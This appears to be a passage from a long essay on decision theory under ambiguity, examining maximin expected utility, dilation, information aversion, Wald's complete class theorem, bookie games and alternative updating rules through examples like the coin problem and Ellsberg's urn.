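An agent could avoid the problem by sticking to its plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that it would then care about sunk costs, which are money it has already spent and can't recover. Suppose that a yellow ball now pays nothing unless the agent has first paid $3 to raise that prize to $10. After deciding whether to pay, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, the agent bets $10 on red or black. The plans are worth the following amounts, in dollars, to a maximin agent.

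| | Bet on red if the ball isn't yellow | Bet on black if the ball isn't yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | 3.33 | 0 |
| Pay $3 | 0.33 | 3.67 |

The best plan is to pay and then bet on black. If the price had been above $3.33, it would have been not to pay and then to bet on red. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent faces the same bets with the same information whether or not it has paid, except that it is $3 poorer if it has. Yet an agent that sticks to its plan bets on black if it has paid and on red if it hasn't. Economics students learn early to ignore sunk costs, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein think an agent that can't do so has little claim to be rational.

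The agent might also fail to foresee the switch. Suppose it can have the package of red and yellow for free, or pay a small fee to choose between red and black after learning whether the ball is yellow. It pays the fee, intending to bet on black, and then switches to red. It ends up with the package it could have had for free, minus the fee, so it is worse off whatever colour the ball is, and no one in this debate defends choosing this way.

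In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi defends the agent that foresees its own switch. He argues that the two options in the urn example differ in more than their information, because an agent that learns whether the ball is yellow will also bet with its later preferences instead of its present ones. It turns the information down because it wants to commit itself, not because it dislikes knowing things. He compares the agent to a person who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing over a sure 2. The gamble also has a higher average payoff, so this choice doesn't show that the person likes risk. Similarly, a test of whether an agent dislikes information has to offer it two options that differ only in information.

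Information never has negative value for an agent that can commit, because it can commit to a plan that ignores what it learns as well as to plans that use it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example can't show how information can help, since learning whether the ball is yellow makes no new combination of prizes available, so Siniscalchi changes the example. In his version, an uninformed agent chooses between a package that pays $10 on red or yellow and one that pays $10 on black alone. If the agent learns whether the ball is yellow, it can take $10 for a yellow ball and otherwise bet on red or black. An informed agent that could commit would choose to win on black or yellow, which is worth $6.67, while the best uninformed choice is worth $3.33. Without commitment, the agent switches to red when it learns the ball isn't yellow, so its plan is worth only $3.33 and it loses the entire $3.33 gain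 from the information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had considered commitment as an excuse and rejected it. A player in a game may commit in order to change what an opponent does, and a smoker may throw away a packet of cigarettes because the craving will come whatever the smoker thinks now. But the agent made up its set of priors to help it think. If the priors lead to choices the agent dislikes, it can change them, so it shouldn't need to protect itself from its own reasoning.

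Siniscalchi doubts that anyone can distinguish a craving from a preference for red over black in this way, because both come from processes in the brain. He also argues that theorists should study people's preferences only after those people have had a chance to reconsider them. If an agent still has these preferences after thinking them over, it has no reason to be embarrassed, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein are reporting their own taste for consistency.

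Siniscalchi seems to be right on the narrower point. If the agent in the coin problem could commit to a plan in advance, it would gladly see the coin, so "information aversion" is a misleading name for its attitude. But his last argument assumes that the preferences would survive reflection, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein deny. Their evidence is indirect. They cite experiments in which people make the mistake about special cases less often when they can earn a little money for a right answer or talk to each other, and this result may not carry over to ambiguity.

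The coin problem is also a harder case for Siniscalchi than the urn. In the urn example, learning the colour is bad for the agent under some of its priors but not others. If more than a third of the balls are yellow, there are fewer black balls than red, and switching to red is an improvement. In the coin problem, looking costs the agent 5 cents under every prior, so the agent can't even think that refusing both bets might be right.

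### White's painted coin

Philosophers have mostly argued about the beliefs rather than the bets. In 2010 Roger White used a case of dilation to argue that people shouldn't have ranges of probabilities at all. You have no idea whether some claim q is true, but a friend knows. On the heads side of a fair coin, the friend writes whichever of "q" and "not q" is true, and writes the other on the tails side. The friend also paints over the coin's original markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. You toss the coin, and it lands with "q" showing.

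White reasons that the chance of heads was one half before the toss, and seeing "q" shouldn't change that, as you don't know whether "q" is on the heads side. But you do know that q is true if the coin landed heads and false if it landed tails, so q must now have the same probability as heads, one half. Since the toss of a fair coin can't have taught you anything about q, its probability must have been one half all along. Someone who began with a range of 0 to 1 for q must instead say that the probability of heads, for a coin they know to be fair, has spread from one half to anything between 0 and 1. They would have said the same if "not q" had come up, so they could have predicted this change before the toss. This seems to violate the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, roughly that your present opinion should match the opinion you expect to have later.

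One problem with White's argument is that it works equally well against precise probabilities other than one half. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure of q. If the coin lands on "q", you should be 90 per cent sure it landed heads, because the true claim is on the heads side and q is probably true. So the side that lands up can be evidence about heads, and White needs some reason why it isn't when you know nothing about q. The obvious reason is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours any of them. But then White has assumed most of what he set out to prove. The principle also gives different answers depending on how you divide the possibilities. If you know only that a ball is red, blue or green, the probability of red is one half if you ask whether it is red, and a third if you ask which colour it is.

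James Joyce, who defends sets of priors, denies that the toss is irrelevant to heads. When you see "q", you learn that heads and q are either both true or both false. You knew the odds of heads but not those of q, so your ignorance about q now extends to heads. The range of 0 to 1 also leaves out how each prior's two possible updates are related. A prior that puts heads at 0.9 after "q" puts it at 0.1 after "not q", and since each side is equally likely to land up, the average probability of heads is still one half. Every prior in the set therefore satisfies van Fraassen's principle, even though the range as a whole appears to violate it.

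This seems a good defence of the beliefs, but it doesn't help a maximin agent. The dilated probabilities average out to one half only when one follows the same prior through both results, and the agent stops doing this once it has seen the coin. If offered a bet that costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if White's coin lands heads, the agent would accept before the toss but refuse after seeing the coin, whichever side came up.

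Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked in 2008 when an agent would pay not to learn something, and their cases included agents that judge options by their minimum expected utility over a set of priors. A single probability distribution can have the same effect if it treats infinitely many possibilities as equally likely. Suppose someone picks two whole numbers independently, with no number likelier than any other. By symmetry, the first is larger with probability one half. Once the agent sees the first number, it knows that only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so it becomes certain that the second is larger. This happens whatever the first number is. An agent that could pay 50 cents to win $1.10 if the first number is larger would accept before looking and refuse afterwards, just as in the coin problem. Most statisticians exclude such distributions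 by requiring countable additivity, which rules out spreading probability evenly over all the whole numbers. Defenders of maximin expected utility have no equally modest fix, because their problem already arises with a coin and two bets.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, find it compelling that a rational agent may have imprecise beliefs and that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational. They show that these two ideas conflict, because Good's theorem fails under the plausible rules for choosing with imprecise beliefs. They would settle for rules that permit an agent to avoid free evidence but never require the agent to do so.

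Maximin expected utility does not meet this standard, because an agent that foresees its refusals in the coin problem must prefer not to look. A more permissive rule might allow any option that is best under at least one prior. When the selecting coin lands heads, accepting bet 1 is best if p is above 5/11 and refusing it is best if p is below, so the agent may do either. It can look at the coin, accept whichever bet comes up and lose nothing by looking. But the rule also lets it refuse bet 1 after heads and bet 2 after tails, and an agent that would do both loses the same 5 cents by looking.

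## In what sense is the rule not a Bayes rule?

A Bayesian would refuse bet 1 if they believed p was 0.4, and bet 2 if they believed it was 0.6. So someone who sees the maximin agent refuse one bet has no reason to think it isn't a Bayesian with an opinion about the coin.

The two refusals together are harder to explain, because the first requires p to be at most 5/11 and the second requires it to be at least 6/11. Being unsure of p doesn't help a Bayesian, because the expected value of each bet is linear in p. Only the Bayesian's average value of p affects the decision, and that average can't be both at most 5/11 and at least 6/11.

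Even if a maximin agent doesn't claim to have a single probability, its refusals in the coin problem have a fault that doesn't depend on choosing one. Refusing both bets earns nothing, while a plan of accepting whichever bet comes up earns 5 cents on average at every value of p. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible state and better in at least one, and here accepting is better in all of them. The gap is still 5 cents when averaged over values of p, so no prior over p makes refusing both optimal.

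### The complete class theorem

A theorem from statistics explains why a plan that no prior supports is also dominated. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, studied statistical procedures, which are plans for what to do after seeing data. A procedure's risk function gives its expected loss for every possible value of the unknown quantity, and a Bayes solution is a procedure with the lowest average risk under some prior. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not a Bayes solution there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no higher at any value of the unknown quantity. Statisticians therefore lose nothing by considering only Bayes solutions, which is why they call the result the complete class theorem.

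In the finite case, where the conditions are easiest to state, there are finitely many states, observations and actions. If the agent may also randomise, every plan that is optimal for no prior does worse in every state than some plan that is optimal for some prior. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, connect this theorem to a lemma about two-player games. David Pearce proved in 1984 that a strategy is a best reply to some mixture of the opponent's moves unless a mixture of the player's own strategies beats it against every move. The theorem about plans follows with nature as the opponent.

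Whether another plan dominates refusal can depend on whether the agent may randomise. Suppose the selecting coin leads to bet 1 four times in five. Refusing both bets is still not optimal for any value of p, but none of the other three non-randomised plans dominates it, because each loses money on average at p = 0.4 or at p = 0.6. Only a randomised plan dominates refusal, such as the earlier one that accepts bet 1 a quarter of the time and earns 2 cents on average at every p.

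With infinitely many states, a good plan may be optimal only for an "improper" prior, one whose total probability is infinite, such as a prior spread evenly over the whole number line. The coin problem avoids this complication because a plan's expected value is linear in p. Although p can take infinitely many values, it is enough to compare plans at 0.4 and 0.6.

The participant in the online debate who proposed the coin problem claimed that any agent whose decision rule is not "generalized Bayesian" does strictly worse than some generalised Bayes rule. ("Generalised" means that improper priors are allowed.) This is correct in the finite case with randomisation, but Wald's more general result guarantees only a Bayes solution that is at least as good.

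The theorem guarantees only that some Bayes rule does better. A Bayesian who is sure that p is 0.6 accepts only bet 1. If p is actually 0.4, this Bayesian loses 3 cents on average, while an agent that refuses both bets loses nothing. The theorem doesn't show which prior to adopt, so it gives the maximin agent a reason to stop refusing both bets, but not to form an opinion about p.

### When the bookie may know something

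The same participant also wrote that refusing whichever bet comes up is a Bayes rule, for instance for a Bayesian who believes the bookie knows something. The dominance argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the selecting coin and the mystery coin are independent.

Let a be the chance that bet 1 wins when bet 1 comes up, and b the chance that bet 2 wins when bet 2 comes up. If the coins are independent, a is p and b is 1 − p, so at least one of them is a half or more. If the coins may be correlated, both can be low. Each bet breaks even when it wins with probability 5/11, so refusing both is Bayesian for anyone who thinks neither a nor b is above 5/11.

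Even mild suspicion can lead a Bayesian to refuse either bet. Suppose a bookie, rather than a coin, decides which bet to offer, and the agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely. With probability k, the bookie has already seen how the mystery coin landed and offers the losing bet. Otherwise the bookie picks a bet at random. The bet on offer then wins with probability (1 − k)/2, which is 5/11 or less once k reaches 1/11, so a Bayesian who sees a 10 per cent chance of this cheating should refuse either bet. Now suppose that, with probability k, the bookie knows only the coin's bias, which is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and offers the worse bet. The winning probability is then 0.5 − 0.1k, and the Bayesian needs to put k at 5/11 or more to refuse.

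People who refuse odd bets from strangers may therefore be reasoning as good Bayesians. The selecting coin is there to rule out this explanation. If a fair coin determines the bet after someone has fixed p, the bookie's knowledge makes no difference.

Suspicion cannot explain the agent's change of mind. If a Bayesian assigns positive value in advance to accepting whichever bet comes up, then a + b is more than 10/11, so at least one of the two chances is above 5/11 and the Bayesian will accept at least that bet after seeing the coin. This holds for any correlation between the coins. A Bayesian could accept in advance and then refuse after either result only if they valued both bets at exactly zero. A maximin agent values the plan at 5 cents in advance but refuses the bet after either result.

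### Why the plan made in advance is Bayesian

Before the flip, the maximin agent plans to accept whichever bet comes up. A Bayesian would choose the same plan for any p from 5/11 to 6/11, because neither bet then loses money on average. The table shows the best plan at several values of p.

| Value of p | Best plan | Expected value in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Accept only bet 2 | 8 |
| 0.45 | Accept only bet 2 | 5.25 |
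| 0.50 | Accept whichever comes up | 5 |
| 0.55 | Accept only bet 1 | 5.25 |
| 0.60 | Accept only bet 1 | 8 |

A least favourable prior is one under which the best achievable expected utility is lowest. In the coin problem, these are the values of p from 5/11 to 6/11, where the best plan earns 5 cents. Someone who knew that p was 0.4, or knew that it was 0.6, could expect to earn more by accepting only the more promising bet.

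The lowest number in the last column equals the 5 cents that the maximin plan guarantees. No plan can guarantee more, because none earns more than 5 cents when p is one half. Accepting whichever bet comes up earns exactly 5 cents at that p and at least 5 cents at every other, so it is both the maximin plan and the best plan for a Bayesian who puts p at one half. The same argument shows that, in any finite problem with randomised plans and a closed, convex set of priors, the highest minimum that any plan can guarantee equals the best achievable value under a least favourable prior, and the maximin plan is optimal for such a prior.

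After the flip, the agent again chooses as a Bayesian with a least favourable prior would, but the flip has changed which priors are least favourable. If the selecting coin landed heads, only bet 1 is available, and the least favourable values of p run from 0.4 to 5/11. If it landed tails, they run from 6/11 to 0.6. These ranges do not overlap, so although each refusal is the choice of some Bayesian, no single Bayesian would make both.

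### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of mind by treating the decision as a game between the agent and a bookie, in which the agent's loss is the bookie's gain. The bookie may pick any distribution in the agent's set of priors. Grünwald and Halpern study two versions of this game.

In the first game, the bookie picks a distribution, both players see the observation, and then the agent acts. In the second, the bookie picks a distribution after both players see the observation. Each game provably has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the first, the agent's equilibrium strategy is the maximin plan made in advance. In the second, the agent updates every prior on the observation and then chooses the action with the best worst case. The bookie may randomise between distributions, and the agent's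 strategy is then optimal for a Bayesian whose prior is the average of the distributions the bookie uses.

In the first version of the coin problem, the bookie could toss a coin to choose between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. The average is one half, so the agent accepts whichever bet comes up and expects 5 cents. In the second version, the bookie waits for the selecting coin to land, then chooses p = 0.4 if it shows heads and p = 0.6 if it shows tails. The agent refuses the bet and gets nothing.

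The clinic example, in which two-thirds of the patients are ill, works the same way. If the bookie has to choose a distribution before the test, the doctor's best strategy is always to say "ill", which loses a third of a point on average. But if the bookie can wait for the result, it is best to flip a coin, which loses half a point. After a positive test, the bookie can choose a distribution in which two-thirds of patients test positive, half of those are ill, and everyone who tests negative is ill. The overall share of ill patients is still two-thirds, but the doctor now faces even odds. After a negative test, the bookie can choose the same distribution with the two results swapped.

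No single distribution could produce even odds of illness after both results, because half of all patients would then be ill instead of two-thirds. So flipping a coin whatever the result is not optimal under any prior in the doctor's set. Under every prior, it loses half a point on average, while always saying "ill" loses a third.

Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the maximin agent isn't really inconsistent, as long as it is careful about which game it is playing. In the first game, the advance plan is right both before and after the observation, while in the second the cautious choice is right both times. Information can hurt the agent in the second game because the bookie receives it too and may make better use of it.

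This explains where the two answers come from and makes the later refusal hard to defend. In the coin problem, p was settled before the selecting coin landed, so the agent is in the first game. But when it updates each prior and looks for the worst case again, it behaves as if the bookie could still move. Grünwald and Halpern point out that most agents don't face a bookie and just don't know which distribution in the set is correct. Such an agent has even less reason to let the worst case depend on what it has seen.

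They also argue that the rule is less pessimistic than it is reputed to be, because its solution is often optimal for a "maximum entropy" prior, roughly the one that spreads probability most evenly. In the coin problem, that prior is p = 1/2, which is one of the least favourable priors. Their other example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a switch. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. Switching wins two times in three however the host chooses, so the maximin plan is to switch, as people are usually advised to do, and it needs no assumption about the host's choice.

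Once the door is open, the chance that the contestant's first pick was right dilates from 1/3 to anything between 0 and 1/2, depending on the host's habit. Switching then wins at least half the time, and tossing a coin between the two closed doors wins exactly half the time. Because their worst cases are equal, a maximin contestant who updates prior by prior has no reason to prefer switching, even though switching wins two-thirds of the time overall.

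### Choosing as if with a single prior

A maximin agent that sticks to its plans can be hard to tell from a Bayesian, because the advance plan is always a Bayes decision rule. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) makes this point about a "Waldian", a decision maker who chooses a whole plan in the way Wald's theory prescribes. A Waldian's preferences may violate expected utility theory, but the Waldian always chooses as if maximising expected utility, even when following Wald's own worst-case rule.

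Bade proves a similar result for any agent that carries out the plan it judged best in advance. Whatever the agent chooses, some Bayesian with the same utilities could have chosen it too. Bade assumes that the agent can randomise, that it faces finitely many signals and payoff-relevant events, and that it prefers one option to another if the first is better in every state. The result covers maximin expected utility and many other theories of ambiguity aversion.

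The proof is geometric, and the coin problem is small enough to illustrate it. The table gives each plan's average payoff, in cents, for each way the mystery coin can land.

| Plan | Mystery coin lands heads | Mystery coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whichever comes up | +5 | +5 |
| Accept only bet 1 | +30 | −25 |
| Accept only bet 2 | −25 | +30 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Each plan can be drawn as a point, with its payoff on heads on the horizontal axis and its payoff on tails on the vertical axis. The four plans are the corners of a parallelogram, and the randomised plans fill it in. The agent chose the corner at (5, 5). No plan lies both above and to the right of this corner, since the agent would have preferred such a plan. The parallelogram and the region above and to the right of (5, 5) are therefore convex and do not overlap, so a straight line through (5, 5) separates them.

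The Bayesian's prior comes from that line. Its equation is w × (payoff on heads) + (1 − w) × (payoff on tails) = 5, and every available plan lies on or below it. Neither weight can be negative, because the region above and to the right of (5, 5) is on the other side of the line. The weights are therefore probabilities, and no plan is worth more than 5 cents to a Bayesian who gives heads probability w. In this problem the line can tilt a little, so w can be anything from 5/11 to 6/11, the same range as before. No such line passes through the plan of refusing both, at (0, 0), because (5, 5) is above and to the right of it.

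Bade notes that the separating-line argument is old. She uses it to show that if agents keep to their plans, nobody watching their choices can detect ambiguity aversion, and any mixed-strategy equilibrium of a game between such agents is also an equilibrium of a game between Bayesians. Economists who use ambiguity aversion to get new predictions about games have often assumed that players update inconsistently.

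This equivalence is limited because the prior may change with the problem. The maximin agent's refusal of bet 1 alone, its refusal of bet 2 alone and its advance plan in the coin problem each match a different range of p. Someone who saw the agent face these three problems separately would know that it was not a Bayesian with a fixed view of the coin. The theorem applies to all three together only if the agent treats them as one problem and chooses a single plan for everything it might face.

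### Buying and selling before the price is known

Greinecker and Kuzmics show that market prices can select the bet, as the coin does in the coin problem. In their simplest example, an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a trader can buy or sell at most one unit. A Bayesian who thinks the higher value has probability β values the asset at 2β − 1, buys below that price and sells above it. A maximin trader whose range for β is 0.4 to 0.6 buys only below −0.2, sells only above 0.2, and does not trade at prices in between. Economists have used this gap to explain why many people stay out of the stock market.

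Now suppose the trader must place a limit order before learning the price. In this model, a limit order states how much to buy or sell at each possible price. An order that does nothing between −0.2 and 0.2 is a poor one. If every price in that gap is equally likely and the price carries no information about the asset's value, the trader could buy below 0 and sell above 0. Within the gap, this means buying half the time, at an average price of −0.1, and selling half the time, at an average price of 0.1. The asset's value cancels out, so the average profit is 0.1 whether the asset turns out to be worth 1 or −1.

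In Raiffa's argument the agent had to toss a coin, but this trader does not have to randomise, because the price already varies. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that randomising is unnecessary much more generally, including when prices are informative and the trader is unsure how they relate to values. If a limit order is not optimal under any single belief, some other non-random limit order does better in every state. Maximin traders therefore place only orders that a Bayesian with the same attitude to risk could place. The belief that makes the order optimal can also come from the trader's own set of priors, once the set includes its limits and averages, so the Bayesian need not hold extreme opinions.

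If people trade through limit orders, ambiguity aversion explains less about financial markets than many economists have supposed. But this result applies only to traders who choose an order before seeing the price. A trader who sees the price first and then applies the rule is in the same position as the agent after the flip, and will still refuse to trade in the gap.

### Perry and Caul

Bayesians sometimes try to reproduce the agent's refusals instead of ruling them out. Nate Soares, a critic of the rule, describes two such attempts in the essay *Knightian uncertainty*.

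Paranoid Perry believes that nature resolves all ambiguity in whatever way is worst for Perry. It thinks p will be 0.4 if it takes bet 1 and 0.6 if it takes bet 2, so it refuses each bet on its own. If it takes both, it gains 10 cents whatever nature does, so it accepts the pair. Perry maximises expected utility, but it believes that its choice affects the coin. The argument that no single p supports both refusals does not apply to Perry, because it doesn't use a single p for both choices.

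Perry has trouble imitating the agent throughout the coin problem. To accept in advance, Perry has to believe that nature will set one value of p for the whole plan, but to refuse after the flip, it has to believe that nature can still set p to suit the bet that came up. These beliefs correspond to Grünwald and Halpern's two games, and the coin landing would not make a Bayesian switch between them. If Perry thought nature could set p after the flip, it would refuse from the start.

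Cautious Caul believes that a separate world exists for each possible value of p, with a version of itself in each. It cares only about the version with the worst odds, which depends on its action. If Caul takes bet 1, this is the version in the world where p is 0.4, and if it takes bet 2, the one where p is 0.6. Caul's utility for an action is therefore the lowest expected number of dollars across the worlds, so it follows the maximin rule in dollars by maximising its own utility.

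Caul's case shows less than Perry's, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on everything the agent's action might have led to. Wald's theorem has content because the payoffs in each state are fixed before we ask whether any probabilities over the states would justify the choice. Soares thinks both characters are unreasonable and that the rule inherits their faults.

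### The Game of Drawers

Soares's main objection is that the rule makes the agent cautious about only one arbitrary part of its uncertainty and lets it gamble freely with the rest. In his example, there are two boxes, each with drawers A and B. The agent faces one of them, has Knightian uncertainty about which, and must open a drawer.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300: average $3 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500: average $5 | $3 |
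| Drawer B | Gain $2 | Gain $10 | $2 |

Soares expects most people to open drawer B and take the sure gain. The maximin agent opens drawer A because its lowest average payoff is higher, and loses $1,000 99% of the time. The agent guards against having the less favourable box but ignores the much larger risk within the drawer.

A Bayesian who is more than 5/6 sure of having box 1 would also choose drawer A, so the example is not a case of dominance. The least favourable prior is certainty that the box is box 1, and the maximin agent's choice is optimal under that prior. The agent therefore does follow a Bayes decision rule here, and Soares's complaint has to be about which Bayes rule the agent follows.

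The example also seems persuasive mostly because its payoffs are in dollars. Few people would accept a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to raise their average gain from $2 to $3, but Soares says such caution belongs in the utilities. Once the numbers in the table reflect how bad a large loss is, drawer A becomes worse in both boxes and the maximin agent opens drawer B. If the numbers are already utilities, a Bayesian who knew the box was box 1 would take the same 99 per cent risk of losing 1,000, so the maximin agent is no more reckless than a Bayesian about risks with known odds.

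The remaining objection is that drawer B is worse by only $1 in box 1 but better by $5 in box 2, and the rule gives no weight to the second difference. A defender can reply that the agent has no idea how likely box 2 is, so it has no weight to give. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also isn't always arbitrary. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent knows how many balls are red but not how many are black. Grünwald and Halpern make a similar point about the Monty Hall problem, where it is natural to treat the host's habit as unknown. The reply is weaker for a case like the mystery coin if the agent has only a vague sense of how biased coins can be, because someone then has to justify stopping the range at 0.4 rather than 0.39.

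Soares gives a better example against the rule, involving a tennis match that has already finished. The agent is sure that its probability for Anabel having won should be either 0 or 1, but has Knightian uncertainty about which. A bookie offers a bet at a billion to one on whichever player the agent chooses. The agent refuses because, in the worst case for either choice, that player is certain to have lost. Any Bayesian would give at least one player a probability of one half or more, and accept. The agent could choose the player by tossing a coin and have a one-half chance of winning the bet whoever won the match, so refusing is dominated, as in the coin problem. A maximin agent that could bind itself to the result of the toss would take the bet, but one that reconsidered after the toss would refuse again.

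Soares would ask such an agent why it isn't rich. For the mystery coin alone, the agent can answer that a Bayesian who takes bet 1 gets richer on average only if p is above 5/11, and that it doesn't know whether p is. That answer doesn't work for the coin problem, because accepting whichever bet comes up makes money on average at every p.

He also complains that an agent who follows the rule must play defensively forever, however favourable the world turns out to be. Whether this is true depends on the set of priors. Suppose the agent watches 1,000 tosses of the mystery coin and 600 land heads. If the set includes a prior that is certain p is 0.4, the tosses don't change that prior, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence can change a probability of one, so the agent keeps refusing bet 1. If every prior in the set instead gives some minimum weight to each part of the range of p, the tosses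 shift all of them towards 0.6, and the agent starts to accept the bet.

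## Can the inconsistency be removed by updating differently?

Bayes' theorem determines how to update a single prior. An agent with a set of priors can also drop some of them when it learns something, or start with a different set. In the coin problem, the agent abandons its plan because it keeps every value of p from 0.4 to 0.6 after the flip and then looks for the worst one again. Economists have proposed other updating rules, and under some of them the agent's choices before and after the flip agree.

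### Two demands that conflict

In the coin problem, the agent plans to accept bet 1 if the selecting coin lands heads, because accepting both bets is worth 5 cents and accepting only bet 2 is worth −3. If tails led to no bet at all, the agent would plan to refuse bet 1 after heads, because accepting it would be worth −3 cents and refusing would be worth nothing.

Suppose the coin has landed heads. The agent faces the same bet with the same information in both problems, so consequentialism requires the same choice. But dynamic consistency requires the agent to accept the bet in the first problem and refuse it in the second. A Bayesian never faces this conflict, because accepting bet 1 after heads adds half the bet's expected value to the plan's, whatever happens after tails.

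Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton in 1993, and Paolo Ghirardato in 2002, proved general results of this kind. As Bade summarises them, an agent cannot be averse to ambiguity if its preferences after every event it considers possible are both dynamically consistent and consequentialist. An ambiguity-averse agent can sometimes meet both demands for one particular observation, but not for every such event.

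The results also assume that the agent cares only about what it receives in each state, not the order in which it learns things, which economists call reduction. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) mentions two theories that drop this assumption, by Wang (2003) and Hayashi (2005). Most of the literature keeps reduction and gives up something else. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) sorts the theories into those that abandon consequentialism, those that abandon dynamic consistency, and those that keep both by restricting the agent's beliefs.

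### Bade's theorem about coins

Bade proves a version of the conflict that needs only a coin. Suppose an agent can randomise, is dynamically consistent and is weakly averse to ambiguity. Suppose also that learning how an independent coin landed never changes its preferences about anything else, whatever it had planned. Then its preferences satisfy the independence axiom, so it is a Bayesian.

The mystery coin illustrates the proof. Suppose the agent can choose freely between bet 1, bet 2 and no bet, and can flip a fair coin of its own. Its best plan is to take bet 1 after heads and bet 2 after tails, which is worth 5 cents. If the agent is consistent, then after heads it must like bet 1 at least as much as no bet. But the flip was independent of the mystery coin and didn't change the agent's preferences, so it must have liked bet 1 at least as much as no bet before the flip too. This contradicts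 the value of −6 cents it gave bet 1 before the flip.

The same argument works against any agent that gains from hedging, meaning that it strictly prefers some mixture of two equally good options to either one. We can add a third option that is slightly better than the first two but worse than the mixture, as not betting is here. The agent's best plan then sometimes selects an option it likes less than another available one. When that happens, the agent must either change its preferences or abandon its plan.

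So no updating rule can get a maximin agent out of the dilemma it faced in Raiffa's problem.

### Keeping only the likeliest priors

Prior-by-prior conditioning treats every prior as equally credible, even one that made the observation very unlikely. In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied an alternative called maximum-likelihood updating. The agent keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability and applies Bayes' theorem to those.

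Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes a compromise that keeps every prior whose probability for the observation is at least some fraction of the highest. In his example, Kate is saving for retirement and consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay level or shrink. She then sees unemployment rise, which rules out growth. The experts had put the probability of no growth at 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she would listen only to the third expert, though the second's probability was nearly as high. If the fraction is one half, Kovach's rule drops only the first expert.

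None of this helps in the coin problem. Every prior in the agent's set gives the selecting coin a one-half chance of landing heads, so they all pass Kovach's test, however strict it is. The agent keeps the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6 and refuses the bet, as before.

In Ellsberg's urn, where the observation does favour some priors, maximum-likelihood updating only moves the inconsistency. A ball that is not yellow is most probable if all 60 unknown balls are black, so after learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent keeps only that prior and bets on black. This was its plan if a yellow ball pays $100, but it had planned to bet on red if a yellow ball pays nothing.

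Heyen found a further oddity using two urns, each holding a white ball, a black ball and a third ball that is either white or black. A fair coin determined the third ball's colour in the first urn, but the agent knows nothing about how it was chosen in the second. The chance of drawing black is 1/2 from the first urn and could be as low as 1/3 from the second, so a maximin agent prefers to bet on black from the first.

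Someone now draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back. The chance of drawing black from the first urn rises to 5/9. For the second urn, Heyen has the agent keep only the priors that gave a black draw at least four-fifths of the highest probability any prior gave it. Updating these priors by Bayes' theorem puts the chance that the third ball is black at 3/4 or more, and so the chance of drawing black at 7/12 or more. The agent now prefers to bet on the second urn, which it knew less about, though it has seen the same evidence from both. Discarding priors has made it more confident about the second urn than a single draw seems to justify.

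### Rectangular sets

Another approach changes the set of priors before the agent learns anything. Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that an agent can be both consistent and consequentialist about a particular observation if its set of priors is rectangular. Suppose that the agent will learn whether an event E happened. The set is rectangular if, for any three members q₁, q₂ and q₃, it also contains the distribution q₄ defined by

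q₄(F) = q₃(E) · q₁(F | E) + q₃(not E) · q₂(F | not E)

for every event F. In other words, the agent can take its probability for E from one prior, its beliefs after E from another and its beliefs after not-E from a third, and the result will still be in the set.

With such a set, a single prior can combine the worst case of every branch. The value the agent assigns to a plan in advance is therefore the lowest possible average of the plan's values in the branches, and taking a separate minimum in each branch after the observation does not lower it further.

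The agent's set of priors in the coin problem is not rectangular. Each prior has the same p after heads as after tails, so a distribution that combines p = 0.4 after heads with p = 0.6 after tails lies outside the set. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add every such combination. Before the flip, accepting whichever bet comes up is then worth −6 cents, because each bet wins with probability 0.4 in the new worst case, as in the earlier case where someone picks the mystery coin after seeing the selecting coin land. The agent now refuses both before and after the flip, so it would pay nothing to avoid looking.

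This agent is consistent but no better off. It gets nothing whether or not it looks, although accepting would earn 5 cents on average at every value of p. It refuses because it has added priors under which the selecting coin affects the mystery coin, even though it knows there is no such effect.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) generalises the idea. An agent that takes the worst case after seeing data can be represented as an agent that plans in advance with a larger set of joint beliefs. The paper then examines whether enlarging the set changes how the agent values options that don't depend on the data. In the coin problem it doesn't, because the overall chance that the mystery coin lands heads is the average of the two branches' values of p. That chance still lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so bet 1 by itself is still worth −6 cents.

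Enlarging the set does more damage in Ellsberg's urn. Suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. Across the original priors, the lowest probability that the ball is not yellow is 1/3, and the lowest probability that it is red, given that it is not yellow, is also 1/3. Combining these gives red a probability of 1/9, and other combinations give it a probability of 1. The agent knew that 30 of the 90 balls were red, but the enlarged set includes priors that contradict this. The agent now values a bet on red at 1/9, on black at 0, on red-or-yellow at 1/3 and on black-or-yellow at 0, so it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices.

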